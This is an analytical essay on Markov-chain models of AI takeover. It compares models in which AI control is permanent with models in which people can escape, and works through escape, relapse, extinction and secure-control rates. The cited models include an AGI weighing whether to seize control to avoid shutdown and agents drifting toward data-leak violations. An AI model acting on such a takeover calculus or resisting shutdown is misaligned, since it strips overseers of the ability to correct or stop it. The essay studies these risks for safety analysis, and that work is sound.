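# Absorbing versus metastable states in stochastic models of AI takeover

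## What do the two kinds of model assume about control once it is lost?

A stochastic model of AI takeover simplifies the future to random moves between a few states. In one state people control the most powerful AI systems, and in another the AI systems control the world. The modeller sets the probability of each move, and the model then gives the probability of each state at any date. Some models leave out the move from AI control back to human control, which makes AI control an absorbing state, one the world never leaves after entering it. Others give that move a small probability, which makes AI control metastable, meaning that it lasts a very long time but eventually ends.

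### Takeover and loss of control

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would raise, describes the usual idea of an AI takeover. AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer to be fully in control, and may disempower the people trying to control them.

"Loss of control" is a wider and less settled term. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI risks, it means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition covers both metastable states, where recovery is extremely costly and the chance of escape is small but positive, and absorbing states, where recovery is impossible and that chance is zero. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides scenarios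 by the same distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a softer phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", which describes what people can see at the time and fits either model. Its definition includes both control that people passively hand over and control that AI systems actively undermine.

Some researchers use "loss of control" for much less severe situations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, though they might still be able to switch it off. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions in circulation and finds that they differ on whether control can ever be regained.

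Here, human control (H) is the state in which people can still correct, replace or shut down the most powerful AI systems, even if they cannot predict what those systems will do. AI control (A) is the state in which AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot remove them by ordinary means.

*Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, an article by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, assumes that A never ends: "A successful takeover is permanent." It defines a successful takeover as one in which a superintelligent AI controls virtually every aspect of the world. The closest it comes to a reason for permanence is that such an AI could stop any other AI from taking over, so a takeover can happen only once. This doesn't rule out a breakdown of the ruling system or people winning power back. The advantages that PauseAI lists in support of the takeover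 itself, such as speed and the ability to run many copies, would presumably help an AI keep power too, but they support a low chance of escape rather than no chance.

### A chain with two states

The simplest model that can represent both assumptions is a Markov chain with the two states H and A. A Markov chain is a random process in which the chance of the next move depends only on the current state. This chain's only parameters are the takeover rate, λ, which is the chance per year of moving from H to A, and the escape rate, μ, which is the chance per year of moving from A back to H.

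A rate is a chance per unit of time, measured over a very short interval. A rate of 0.01 per year means a chance of about 0.01/365 on any given day. Over a year this adds up to 0.995%, slightly under 1%, because the world can leave a state only while it is still in it. If the rate λ is constant, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. The probability that human control lasts t years without a break is then e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. A constant rate also means that neither wear nor learning changes the risk, so a world that has stayed under human control for fifty years faces the same risk in its fifty-first year as it did in its first.

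The probability of AI control at a given date follows from some simple bookkeeping. Let p be the probability that the world is in A. It grows as worlds in H fall to AI systems, at the rate λ(1 − p), and it shrinks as worlds in A escape, at the rate μp. So

dp/dt = λ(1 − p) − μp

and for a world that starts under human control the solution is

p(t) = λ/(λ+μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t)).

With μ = 0 this reduces to 1 − e^(−λt), which is the chance that a takeover has happened at all.

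If the takeover rate λ is 0.01 per year, the average wait for a takeover is 100 years. The escape rate μ is zero in the absorbing version. In the metastable version, suppose it is 0.0001 per year, for a mean escape time of 10,000 years. These rates are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. After 50 years, the chance of AI control is 39.3% in both versions. After 100 years, it is 63.2% in the absorbing version and 62.9% in the metastable version.

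The gap is about a quarter of a percentage point. Only about 0.37% of possible histories contain an escape within the first century, because most takeovers in that period are too recent for an escape rate of 0.0001 to have had much effect. In a little over a quarter of those histories, AI systems have already taken control again by year 100. The two models are therefore practically the same on a human timescale, and nobody could tell them apart using a forecast for this century or by watching a single world for a hundred years.

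The two kinds of model agree only while the escape rate is small compared with one over the length of the period, so even a tiny escape rate makes a large difference over very long periods. If the escape rate μ were 0.01 per year, the same as the takeover rate, the chance of AI control after a hundred years would be 43.2%.

### Absorbing, transient and metastable

A state is absorbing if every rate out of it is zero. It is transient if the system has some chance of leaving it and never returning. When μ = 0, A is absorbing and H is transient, so human control ends at some point and does not return. When μ is above zero, however small, neither state is absorbing or transient, because the system will eventually return to each of them.

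"Metastable" is harder to define because it depends on a comparison of times. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (Di Gesù, Lelièvre and colleagues, 2016) defines it exactly for systems of atoms, which often stay in one region of their possible arrangements for a long time before hopping to another. A region is metastable if the typical time to leave it is much longer than the time the system takes to settle inside it. The system has settled when the probability distribution over its arrangements, given that it has not yet left, stops changing. After that, how the system entered no longer matters, and the remaining time until it leaves has an exactly exponential distribution.

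The result of Di Gesù and colleagues is the best available reason for giving AI control one constant escape rate, and it also shows when that would be a mistake. In the first years after a takeover, there might still be engineers who know how to run a power grid without AI, and armies that answer to people. Two centuries later there might be neither. A single rate μ is adequate if conditions settle within a few decades and escape takes thousands of years, but not if most escapes would come early or not at all. The result concerns particles under random forces, and it is an open question whether a world ruled by AI systems would settle in a comparable way.

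Physicists often add the condition that a system is unlikely to return to a metastable state once it has left. *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures* (Bianchi and Gaudillière, 2011) starts from an older description by Joel Lebowitz and Oliver Penrose that includes this condition, and in which the system also consists of a single phase and takes a long time to leave. The paper's example is freezing fog. The droplets stay liquid until they hit the ground or a tree, then freeze into hard rime and do not become liquid again until the temperature or pressure changes.

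By that description, human control (H) is the state in the worked example that most resembles the fog. It lasts a hundred years on average, and once it ends the world seldom returns to it. AI control (A) fails the last condition, because a world that escapes it falls back after another hundred years on average. A is therefore metastable only in the looser sense that it lasts a very long time but does end. The definition in *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains* allows different metastable states for different time scales. In the example, H is durable on a scale of months but brief on a scale of tens of thousands of years.

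Some writing about AI risk treats human control itself as only metastable, though without the mathematics. PauseAI calls a world that contains an AI capable of takeover, but not yet taken over, "fundamentally unstable", and considers an attempt a matter of time. Similarly, in the chain, any constant λ above zero leads to an eventual takeover with probability one. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a loss of control once a malfunction triggers it. They think society will probably reach this state and will then need to keep it in "perennial suspension". In the chain, that means keeping λ low every year. The chance of a takeover within a century is 9.5% at λ = 0.001, compared with 63.2% at λ = 0.01.

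### Why a modeller might make AI control final

A state can be absorbing because of a physical fact. Human extinction is the clear case, since nobody remains to retake control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from disempowerment and insist that extinction needs its own argument, because human populations are scattered and some could survive even the ruin of global institutions. If a modeller combines AI rule and human extinction into one absorbing "takeover" state, the model treats AI rule as permanent too, without any argument for it.

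A state can also be absorbing by definition. For Sienicki and Sienicki, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. No world can leave such a state, because a world that did would never have been in it. If people overthrew an AI regime after three hundred years, they would never have been permanently disempowered under this definition, though nobody could have known that in year 200. The escape rate is therefore zero by definition, and all the uncertainty is about which takeovers belong in the state. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove permanence. The word "permanent" is disputed for reasons like this.

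The remaining reason is convenience. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when a self-interested artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do better to seize control than to cooperate. At each step the AGI earns a reward r, and people shut it down with a fixed probability p. It can instead take a one-time penalty C and move to an absorbing "autonomy state", where no one can shut it down. Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, "to keep the analysis simple". If the AGI values each step's reward at 99% of the one before and p is 1%, cooperation is worth about 50 times r, while a takeover is worth 99 times r, minus C. The figure of 99 holds only if the rewards never stop. This simplification is reasonable in a study of motives, but it is not evidence that a real takeover would last.

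*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents an earlier model in which defeat is final for much the same reason. A movement that wants to keep AI from replacing people competes with one that wants unchecked deployment. The contest moves along a row of battlefields, one step at a time, and with probability one it ends with one side having won them all. If every battle is a coin toss and the pro-human side is split into two parts and its opponents into three, the pro-human side wins the contest 40% of the time. Both sides are human movements, so a win for deployment is not yet AI control in the sense of A. The defeated side can never regroup, but only because the rules of this kind of model end the game there.

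### What two states leave out

The battlefields in the middle of that row represent partial control, which H and A cannot express. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it is not binary. People can lose it at one level and keep it at another, and one group can be in control while another is not. The paper also points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI systems disrupt enough of what people depend on. A world like that fits neither state. A modeller who wants only two states has to decide where to draw the line between them, and the choice affects both rates. If the line is at the first serious loss of influence, the world will cross it often and cross back fairly often, whereas a later line makes crossings in both directions rare.

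The models also don't represent several AI systems with different aims. Saklakov leaves that case to future work, and PauseAI rules it out by assuming that the first successful AI blocks all the others. If one AI system overthrew another, the world would still be in A, so the chain would show no transition, even if the new ruler were far easier to remove than the old one. War between AI systems might also give people a chance to regain control. The single rate μ has to average over all these possibilities.

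The chain also doesn't account for learning. People who had escaped from AI control once would presumably be more careful the second time, or else weaker and easier to overcome, but the Markov assumption gives them the same λ as before.

Finally, the rates may drift. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control eroding through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions rather than a coup. Each gain in efficiency deepens dependence on AI, until removing it from essential infrastructure and markets would risk their collapse. On that account λ rises over time, and the constant-rate formula gets the timing of the risk wrong even when it gets the total right. Suppose λ climbs steadily from zero to 0.02 per year over a century, so its average is still 0.01. The chance that a takeover has happened by year 100 is 63.2%, as before, but by year 50 it is only 22.1%, compared with 39.3%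 at the constant rate. The recovery rate μ would also be lower the longer people had relied on AI systems to run everything.

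## How does a small chance of escape change the long-run probabilities?

Over a century, an escape rate of 0.0001 per year barely changes the chance of AI control. Over an unlimited period, its effect depends on which other states the model includes. If human control (H) and AI control (A) are the only states, the escape rate still changes very little. If people can also reach a state in which they never lose control again, even a tiny escape rate raises a 50% chance of reaching that state to 100%. If humanity can die out under AI control, the effect depends on how the escape rate compares with the extinction rate.

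The examples below add these states one at a time. Unless stated otherwise, the takeover rate λ and the securing rate κ, the chance per year of making human control permanently safe, are both 0.01 per year. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

### Two states: escape and relapse

When the escape rate μ is zero, the chance that humans have never lost control falls to 0.7% after 500 years and 0.005% after 1,000. A takeover is certain eventually, and the world then stays in A.

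This certainty depends on the takeover rate not falling too fast. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) gives the general rule for robots that learn without being reset after a mistake. To find a robot's chance of still being in a recoverable state, one multiplies together one minus the risk at each step. This product goes to zero if the risk never falls below some positive floor, but not if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose the takeover rate λ starts at 0.01 per year and shrinks by about 1% a year. The yearly risks then add up to about 1 over all time, and human control lasts forever with a probability of about e^(−1), or 37%.

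Now keep λ constant and let μ be 0.0001 per year, so that AI control lasts 10,000 years on average. A takeover is still certain, but so is a later escape, and another takeover after that. The number of moves from H to A can never differ by more than one from the number of moves back. Over a long period, the two kinds of move must therefore happen equally often:

λ × (share of time in H) = μ × (share of time in A).

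Since the two shares add up to one,

long-run share of A = λ/(λ+μ) = 0.01/0.0101 = 99.0%.

A state's long-run share is the fraction of time the world spends in it over an unlimited period. In this chain, it is also the probability that the world is in that state at a very distant date, whichever state it started in. A million years would contain about 99 periods of human control, averaging a century each, for a total of about 9,900 years.

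The escape rate lowers the long-run share of AI control from 100% to 99%. The effect is small because people keep control for an average of only a hundred years after each escape. If they kept it for a thousand years on average (λ = 0.001), the share of A would be 91%. It would fall to 50% if they kept control for an average of 10,000 years, the same as the AI systems. These shares depend only on the ratio of λ to μ, so making both rates ten times smaller would make changes of control less frequent but leave the shares the same.

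In this chain, rounding a very small escape rate μ down to zero causes only a very small error, even over unlimited time. As μ approaches zero, the long-run probability of AI control, λ/(λ+μ), rises smoothly to 100%, which is its value when AI control is permanent.

### Adding secure human control

That stops being true once the world can also settle in secure human control (S), where people can no longer lose control, perhaps because they have learned to build powerful AI systems that reliably accept correction. The world moves from H to S at the rate κ and never leaves S. Permanent human control is as much an idealisation as permanent AI control.

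A world in H can now move to either S or A. It leaves H at the combined rate κ + λ = 0.02 per year, so a period of human control lasts 50 years on average, and the chance that it ends in S is κ/(κ+λ), or one half. If μ is zero, the first exit from H is permanent, so half of all possible histories end in S and half in A.

If μ is above zero, however small, the world eventually reaches S with probability one, because each escape gives it another toss. The chance of losing ten tosses in a row is about one in a thousand, and the chance of losing forever is zero. *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, proves that absorption is certain for any chain with finitely many states in which every state has some route to an absorbing one. Over a long enough block of steps, the chance of missing the absorbing states is below one wherever the chain starts. These chances multiply over successive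 blocks, so the chance of never reaching an absorbing state is zero.

The wait is another matter. Let T_H be the mean time to reach S from human control and T_A the mean time from AI control. A world in H waits 50 years and then, half the time, still has the whole wait from A ahead of it. A world in A waits for its escape and then has the wait from H ahead of it:

T_H = 1/(κ+λ) + λ/(κ+λ) × T_A

T_A = 1/μ + T_H.

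With μ = 0.0001, the solution is T_H = 10,100 years and T_A = 20,100 years. The mean escape time is 10,000 years, but half of all escapes are followed by another takeover, so a world in A needs two escapes on average before it reaches S. Two escapes take 20,000 years, and the two periods of human control that follow them add 100 years.

Relapse can matter more than the escape rate. If people never lost control a second time, the mean wait from A would be 10,100 years. If the takeover rate were 0.09 per year, nine in ten escapes would end in relapse, and the mean wait would be 100,100 years at the same escape rate. Preventing relapse cuts the original wait only by half, but a higher relapse rate can lengthen it without limit. These averages assume that μ is known and constant, and uncertainty about μ can make the expected wait much longer.

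For larger chains, solving such equations one by one becomes tedious. The standard tool is the fundamental matrix, which gives the expected time in each non-absorbing state before the chain reaches an absorbing one. In LibreTexts, Q is the table of one-step probabilities among the non-absorbing states, and the fundamental matrix is

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^(−1),

where I is the identity matrix. The power Q^k holds the chances of being in each of those states after k steps, so adding up the powers counts expected visits. The textbook's example is a drunk man who wanders at random along a street with his home at one end and a bar at the other. There are three corners in between. If he starts at the middle one, he is at the three corners once, twice and once on average, and his walk takes four steps.

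With rates per year instead of steps, the same calculation gives years instead of visits. One writes down the rates among H and A, reverses their signs and inverts the matrix. For μ = 0.0001 the result is:

| Starting state | Expected years in H | Expected years in A | Total years before S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| A | 100 | 20,000 | 20,100 |

Both rows have 100 years of human control because the world can reach S only from H, at a rate of 0.01 per year. It therefore spends an average of 100 years in H before reaching S, wherever it starts. Takeovers add long interruptions but don't change that average.

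### Why the order of the limits matters

A world that starts in H has a 50% chance of ending in S if μ is zero. If μ is positive, the chance is 100%, whether μ is one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

An escape rate of one in a billion per year can change the long-run probabilities and still hardly matter to anyone, because its effect depends on how far ahead we look. The table gives the chance that a world starting in H has reached S by a given year.

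| Years from the start | μ = 0 | μ = 0.000001 | μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.2% | 43.2% | 43.3% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 50.2% | 69.5% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 52.4% | 99.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

At any fixed date, a smaller μ brings the chance closer to the figure for permanent AI control. For any fixed μ above zero, a later date brings it closer to 100%. After the first few centuries, the chance is very nearly

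1 − ½ e^(−μt/2)

for small μ, so what matters is the product μt. Someone who fixes t and lets μ shrink sends the product to zero, and the formula gives one half. Someone who fixes μ and lets t grow sends the product to infinity, and the formula gives one. The limits μ → 0 and t → ∞ cannot be swapped, because whichever comes first decides what happens to the product.

The claim that "AI control would be practically permanent" therefore doesn't settle any long-run probability unless the speaker specifies a period. With μ = 0.0001, setting μ to zero makes a forecast for the next thousand years wrong by about two percentage points, but it gives 50% for the eventual outcome when the right answer is 100%.

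After the first few centuries, the probabilities hardly change for a very long time before the final move into S. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) surveys the mathematics of such plateaus, mainly for animal populations that are certain to die out but may first fluctuate around a stable size for a long time. The quasi-stationary distribution is the set of probabilities the process settles into, given that it has not yet reached an absorbing state. Once it has settled, the remaining time until absorption is exponentially distributed, as in Di Gesù and colleagues' definition of metastability.

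In the chain with H, A and S and an escape rate of 0.0001, the quasi-stationary distribution puts 99.5% on AI control and 0.5% on human control. The world gets close to this distribution within a few centuries, and from then on the mean wait for S is 20,050 years. Someone alive in the year 5,000 who knew only that the world had not yet reached S should be 99.5% confident that AI systems were in charge. The chance of reaching S in the next century would be about 0.5%, and it would be the same in the year 15,000 if the world had still not reached S. Méléard and Villemonais call this kind of levelling-off a mortality plateau.

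They also warn that a process may be absorbed before it settles. The plateau is clear here because settling takes about 50 years and absorption about 20,000. If μ were 0.01, settling would take about 45 years and absorption about 262, and AI control would hardly look permanent.

Discounting also removes the puzzle about limits by making the distant future count for little. In Saklakov's model, shutdown and takeover are both permanent, and seizing control is worth 99 times the reward per step, before costs, only because the AGI never loses control. If its control had a 0.0001 chance of ending at each step, with no rewards afterwards, the value would fall only to 98. If the chance were 1%, the same as the chance of shutdown under human control, the value would be 49.7, compared with 50.3 for cooperating, and the AGI would have no reason to seize control even without the costs. Discounting by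 1% a step works roughly like a horizon of a hundred steps, so the chance of escape matters to this AGI only if escape is fairly likely within that time.

### Extinction competes with escape

In the chain with S, people are sure to reach safety eventually because they can wait as long as it takes. From A they wait 20,100 years on average, nearly all of it under AI rule, and the chain leaves out the possibility that they die out first. Adding an extinction state (X) includes it. The world moves from A to X at the extinction rate δ and never returns.

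AI control now ends in one of two ways. The chance that it ends in escape is

r = μ/(μ+δ).

Let P be the chance that a world in H ends in S. It can go there directly, or it can pass through A, escape with probability r, and be back where it started:

P = κ/(κ+λ) + λ/(κ+λ) × r × P.

Solving for P gives

P = κ/(κ + λ(1−r)).

For a world that is already in A, the chance is r times P.

| Escape rate ÷ extinction rate (μ/δ) | AI control ends in escape (r) | Chance of S from H | Chance of S from A |
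|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

μ affects the result only through its ratio to δ. If μ is one in a million per year and δ is one in a hundred million, each period of AI control lasts nearly a million years on average, yet a world in H has a 99% chance of ending in S. If μ is 0.01 and δ is 1, escape is ten thousand times more likely in any given year, but AI control typically kills everyone within about a year, and the chance of ending in S is only 50.2%.

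This also explains the jump from 100% to 50% in the chain without extinction. That chain sets δ to exactly zero, so any positive μ makes eventual escape certain. If μ and δ are both tiny, the chance of ending in S can be anything between 50% and 100%, depending on their ratio. Evidence that people would very rarely escape from AI control is therefore weak evidence about the long-run outcome, unless it comes with evidence about how often people would die out under AI control. The same ratio determines how much a takeover lowers the chance of S, from about 50 percentage points in the table's first row to one point in its last, and so affects the value of preventing a takeover.

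This calculation is weakest in assuming a constant extinction rate. AI systems that had a reason to kill everyone might well do it during the takeover or soon after, when people could still fight back. The chain can represent this roughly by sending some takeovers straight to X. If half of takeovers killed everyone at once, and μ/δ were 100 for the survivors of the other half, the chance of ending in S from H would be 66%, not 99%.

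### A contest in which both victories are final

Few published models of AI and human power give their end states any exit. Park and Tegmark's contest between a pro-human movement and a movement for unchecked AI deployment is a useful one to alter, because its formula is simple. It is a version of the gambler's ruin, the classic problem of a gambler who keeps making small bets until he reaches a target or goes broke. The pro-human movement consists of m parts and its opponents of n parts. The pro-human side wins each battle with probability p. It wins the whole contest if it gets n battles ahead before it falls m battles behind, and the probability of that is

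q = [1 − ((1−p)/p)^m] / [1 − ((1−p)/p)^(m+n)]

as long as p is not exactly one half.

If each side has three parts and p = 0.45, then (1−p)/p is 1.222 and q is 35%. In the simplest version of the model, this value of p corresponds to a deployment movement with 22% more total strength. The deployment side's 55% chance of winning each battle becomes a 65% chance of winning the whole contest.

Suppose we modify Park and Tegmark's model so that each victory has the same tiny chance of breaking down at every step. When one does, the fighting resumes on the nearest battlefield. This variant is not a result of theirs. Neither side now wins for good, so we instead calculate the share of time that each side spends in power.

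As in the two-state chain, the contest must cross each boundary along the row of battlefields equally often in both directions over the long run. Each of the five battlefields between the two victories therefore multiplies the ratio of the deployment side's time in power to the pro-human side's by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.222. Since 1.222 to the fifth power is 2.73, the deployment side is in power 2.73 times as long as the pro-human side, so its long-run share is 73%. The chance of a breakdown cancels out, so the share stays very close to 73% even if a victory lasts a billion steps on average.

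The starting point also stops affecting the long-run probabilities. If victories are final, the deployment side's chance of winning is 26% when the contest starts on the battlefield closest to a pro-human victory and 90% when it starts on the one closest to its own. If victories can break down, its long-run share is 73% in both cases. This is higher than the original 65% because the deployment side is more likely to regain a broken victory. When a deployment victory breaks down, the fighting resumes close to where that side won, and it wins again 90% of the time, compared with 74% for the pro-human side after one of its own victories breaks down.

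The modified contest has no absorbing state, so the usual definition of a quasi-stationary distribution doesn't apply. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to such chains. It replaces the time until absorption with the time until the chain reaches its long-run distribution, and recovers the familiar exponential waiting times. The result requires a reversible chain, one that in the long run makes every move as often as its opposite. A contest along a single row meets this condition, but the chain with extinction doesn't, because it can never leave X.

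Equal chances of breakdown are a strong assumption. The long-run share of a deployment victory would be 96% if it were ten times less likely to break down than a pro-human one, and 21% if it were ten times more likely. These changes are much larger than the gap between 65% and 73%, so the long-run share depends more on how hard each side's victory is to undo than on which side is stronger in battle.

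The pro-human movement also gains more from unity when people can recover from a defeat, because a single unlucky battle no longer decides the outcome. Park and Tegmark prove that against a strong enough opponent the movement does best when it is completely united. With the strengths used above and opponents still in three parts, a united movement wins 71% of battles and 61% of contests, up from 35% of contests when it was in three parts. It still loses 39% of contests because it starts only one lost battle away from final defeat. If victories can break down, the deployment side's long-run share against a united movement is 6%.

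### When the structure of the chain decides the answer

A model with only one absorbing state will usually predict that the world ends up in that state, whatever data the model is fitted to. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives an example on a much smaller scale, using AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks step by step with tools such as email and file access. Its chain has five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has read a password cannot unread it, so in the fitted chain the risk level can only stay the same or rise. The violated level is absorbing because nobody can take back leaked data.

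In Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain, the chance of eventually reaching a violation is 100% from every level, which they say follows from the design of the states. In their 357 recorded runs, 186 (52%) ended in a violation. The rate was 100% for research and communication tasks but only 3% for debugging code. In the runs without a violation, the agents finished their tasks or stopped, and the chain has no state for either outcome.

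The probability of a violation within a limited number of steps is more informative than the long-run probability. An agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps. The fundamental matrix computed from the published transition probabilities gives an average of about 14 steps from the safe level to a violation, but the average run lasted 8.3 steps. The predicted certainty of a violation therefore depends largely on steps that the agents never took. Dhodapkar and Pishori likewise recommend using the probability of a violation within the expected length of a task.

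*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), another study of AI agents, uses a chain with separate absorbing states for success and failure, so the chance of failure is estimated from the data instead of being 100% by design. Adding S to the chain of H and A has the same effect when μ is zero. With the same takeover rate, the chance of eventual takeover falls from 100% in the two-state chain to 50% in the three-state chain.

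A violation can reasonably be absorbing because the violated level records that a leak has happened, and no later event can change that. "A takeover has happened at least once" is absorbing for the same reason, even in a model where people escape the next day. That reason doesn't apply to AI control, which is a condition that may or may not still hold. A modeller who tracks the event instead of the condition makes the state permanent without learning anything about whether people can escape.

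Shaik and Venkataraman ran experiments that changed only the exit. In one, a simulated robot arm moved objects around on a table. As the target positions got closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. The researchers then put a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with one out of reach. The shelf raised the exit rate from zero to a high level without changing the entry rate. This shows that an exit can matter a lot, but it doesn't test a very small chance of escape, because the arm could reach every object that fell onto the shelf.

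Some models combine both kinds of state. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a study by two Federal Reserve researchers, let an AI agent switch back and forth between benign and violating behaviour. Catastrophe is a separate absorbing state, for events such as a payment that nobody can recall. It arrives at a constant rate Λ, so its probability within a time T is

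1 − e^(−ΛT).

Nagaraj and Lee assume that nothing done while the agent is running can change Λ, because the event is over before a monitor can react. Adding monitors therefore does not change this probability. Only measures taken in advance, such as removing the agent's ability to make payments, can lower it.

In one illustration, a period of violating behaviour lasts 600 seconds on average and the mean wait for a catastrophe is 86,400 seconds, or one day. With these figures, 99.3% of violating periods end without a catastrophe, but the chance of a catastrophe is still 63% within a day and 99.9% within a week. The agent almost always recovers from violations, and does so quickly, but it has no safe state to recover into, so it stays exposed until a catastrophe occurs.

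The chain with extinction behaves the same way if people have no means of reaching S. If κ is zero and μ and δ are both 0.0001, half of all periods of AI control end in escape, but extinction is still certain. The mean wait for it from A is 10,100 years, compared with 10,000 years if escape were impossible. Each escape adds about a century of human control, which changes the final outcome only if people can use it to reach S.

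## How can a state that looks permanent in one model be temporary in another?

In the chains above, AI control is permanent if the modeller sets the escape rate μ to zero and temporary if μ is even slightly larger. More detailed models of the underlying process often have no such setting. In those models, a state is permanent if every term that could move the system out of it is zero, and adding a small capacity to recover or random shocks can make it temporary. As these added terms shrink, the escape times they produce grow at very different rates, so "almost permanent" can mean ninety time units in one model and far longer than the age of the universe in another.

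### Relearning from nothing

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe how people lose skills when they hand their work to AI. Their model follows human capability, which runs from 0 to 1, and delegation, D, which is the share of tasks that people leave to AI. The paper writes capability as H, but a small h avoids confusion with the state of human control. Capability changes according to

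dh/dt = α(h + ε)(1 − h)(1 − D) − βhD.

The first term is learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, which gives the factor 1 − D, and they learn faster the more they already know, which gives the factor h + ε. The second term is forgetting, at a rate set by β. In a separate equation, delegation rises while the AI is better at the work than people are, and social pressure adds to the rise. As long as the AI falls short of full human expertise, there are two stable outcomes, and a society's starting point determines which one it reaches: full capability with no delegation, or no capability with full delegation.

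The small number ε represents the ability to relearn from nothing, through schools or training. If ε is zero and capability has fallen to zero, learning has nothing to build on, so the first term vanishes and h stays at zero even if people take back every task. Zero capability is strictly absorbing in this case. With ε = 0.01, the paper's usual value, relearning starts very slowly. Park and colleagues call the state "near-absorbing" and estimate that, with α = 0.05 and no delegation, people would need about 2,000 time units to get back to h = 0.5.

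The equation itself gives a much shorter time. With D = 0 it has an exact solution, and the time from h = 0 to h = 0.5 is

t = ln[(1 + 2ε)/ε] / [α(1 + ε)],

which is about 92 time units. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), the time it would take to get from 0 to 1 if people went on learning at their initial speed. They don't, because relearning feeds on itself. The first 50 time units bring capability to only about 0.10, but the next 42 bring it to 0.5. Elsewhere in the same paper, a sensitivity analysis gives recovery times of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25. These agree closely with the exact solution if people start from h = 0.01 instead of zero.

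| ε | Time from h = 0 to h = 0.5 | 1/(αε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 20,000 |
| 0.000001 | 276 | 20,000,000 |

Each tenfold cut in ε adds about 46 time units, so the wait grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε. Even an extremely small recovery term can bring people back fairly soon.

Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. That could still be right if people learn slowly enough. Fitting the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, they estimate α at 0.013. Read as a yearly rate, this gives a recovery time of about 350 years at ε = 0.01. Doubling α would halve that time, while doubling ε would shorten it by only about 54 years. The long recovery would therefore be due mainly to slow learning, and much less to how close to zero people had fallen. Park and colleagues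 say that current evidence supports the rates in their model but not its structural predictions, such as the two stable outcomes.

Even with ε at zero, recovery is still possible, because forgetting slows as less skill remains and capability never quite falls to zero. If capability has fallen to 0.01 and people then take back all their tasks, it again takes 92 time units to return to 0.5. In effect, ε guarantees a small remnant of skill that a society might have had anyway.

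### Full delegation is still a trap

All these recovery times assume that people have already taken their work back. At D = 1 the learning term is zero for any ε, because nobody practises anything. The delegation equation also contains the factor 1 − D, so delegation stays constant too. If delegation falls slightly below 1 while the AI is still the better worker, it rises back to 1. Nothing in the two equations ends full delegation, so ε allows recovery only after someone has stopped using the AI.

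This limits what we can learn from the model about AI control (A), where people can't simply set D to zero. The recovery term describes how long people would take to relearn how to run a power grid after AI control had ended. That time adds to the mean escape time, and a relapse is probably more likely until people have relearned.

Park and colleagues do include one kind of interruption. In a simulation of 100 people, the AI sometimes fails at random and everyone has to work unaided for one step. With a highly capable AI, average capability settles at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. This increase comes from random events outside the equations, which cannot produce it alone.

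### Noise and the height of the barrier

Physicists have a standard way to calculate how long random events take to dislodge a stable system. A simple example is a ball in a landscape with two valleys, or "wells", separated by a ridge. The ball's position, x, might be the share of power that AI systems hold, with human control in one valley and AI control in the other. The ball rolls downhill and, if nothing disturbs it, stays in the valley it reaches, so both states are permanent.

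Now let small random pushes act on the ball all the time:

dx = −U′(x) dt + σ dW.

U(x) is the height of the landscape, dW stands for independent random pushes with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and σ is the noise intensity. Most pushes cancel out, but sooner or later a long run of them in the same direction carries the ball over the ridge. How long this takes depends on the barrier, ΔU, which is the height of the ridge above the valley floor. For a barrier that is high compared with the noise, Kramers' formula gives

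mean wait ≈ 2π / √(U″(floor) × |U″(ridge)|) × e^(2ΔU/σ²).

The square root contains the curvatures of the valley floor and the ridge, and it usually matters much less than the exponential. If 2ΔU/σ² is 10, the exponential is about 22,000. Halving σ raises it to about 2 × 10^17.

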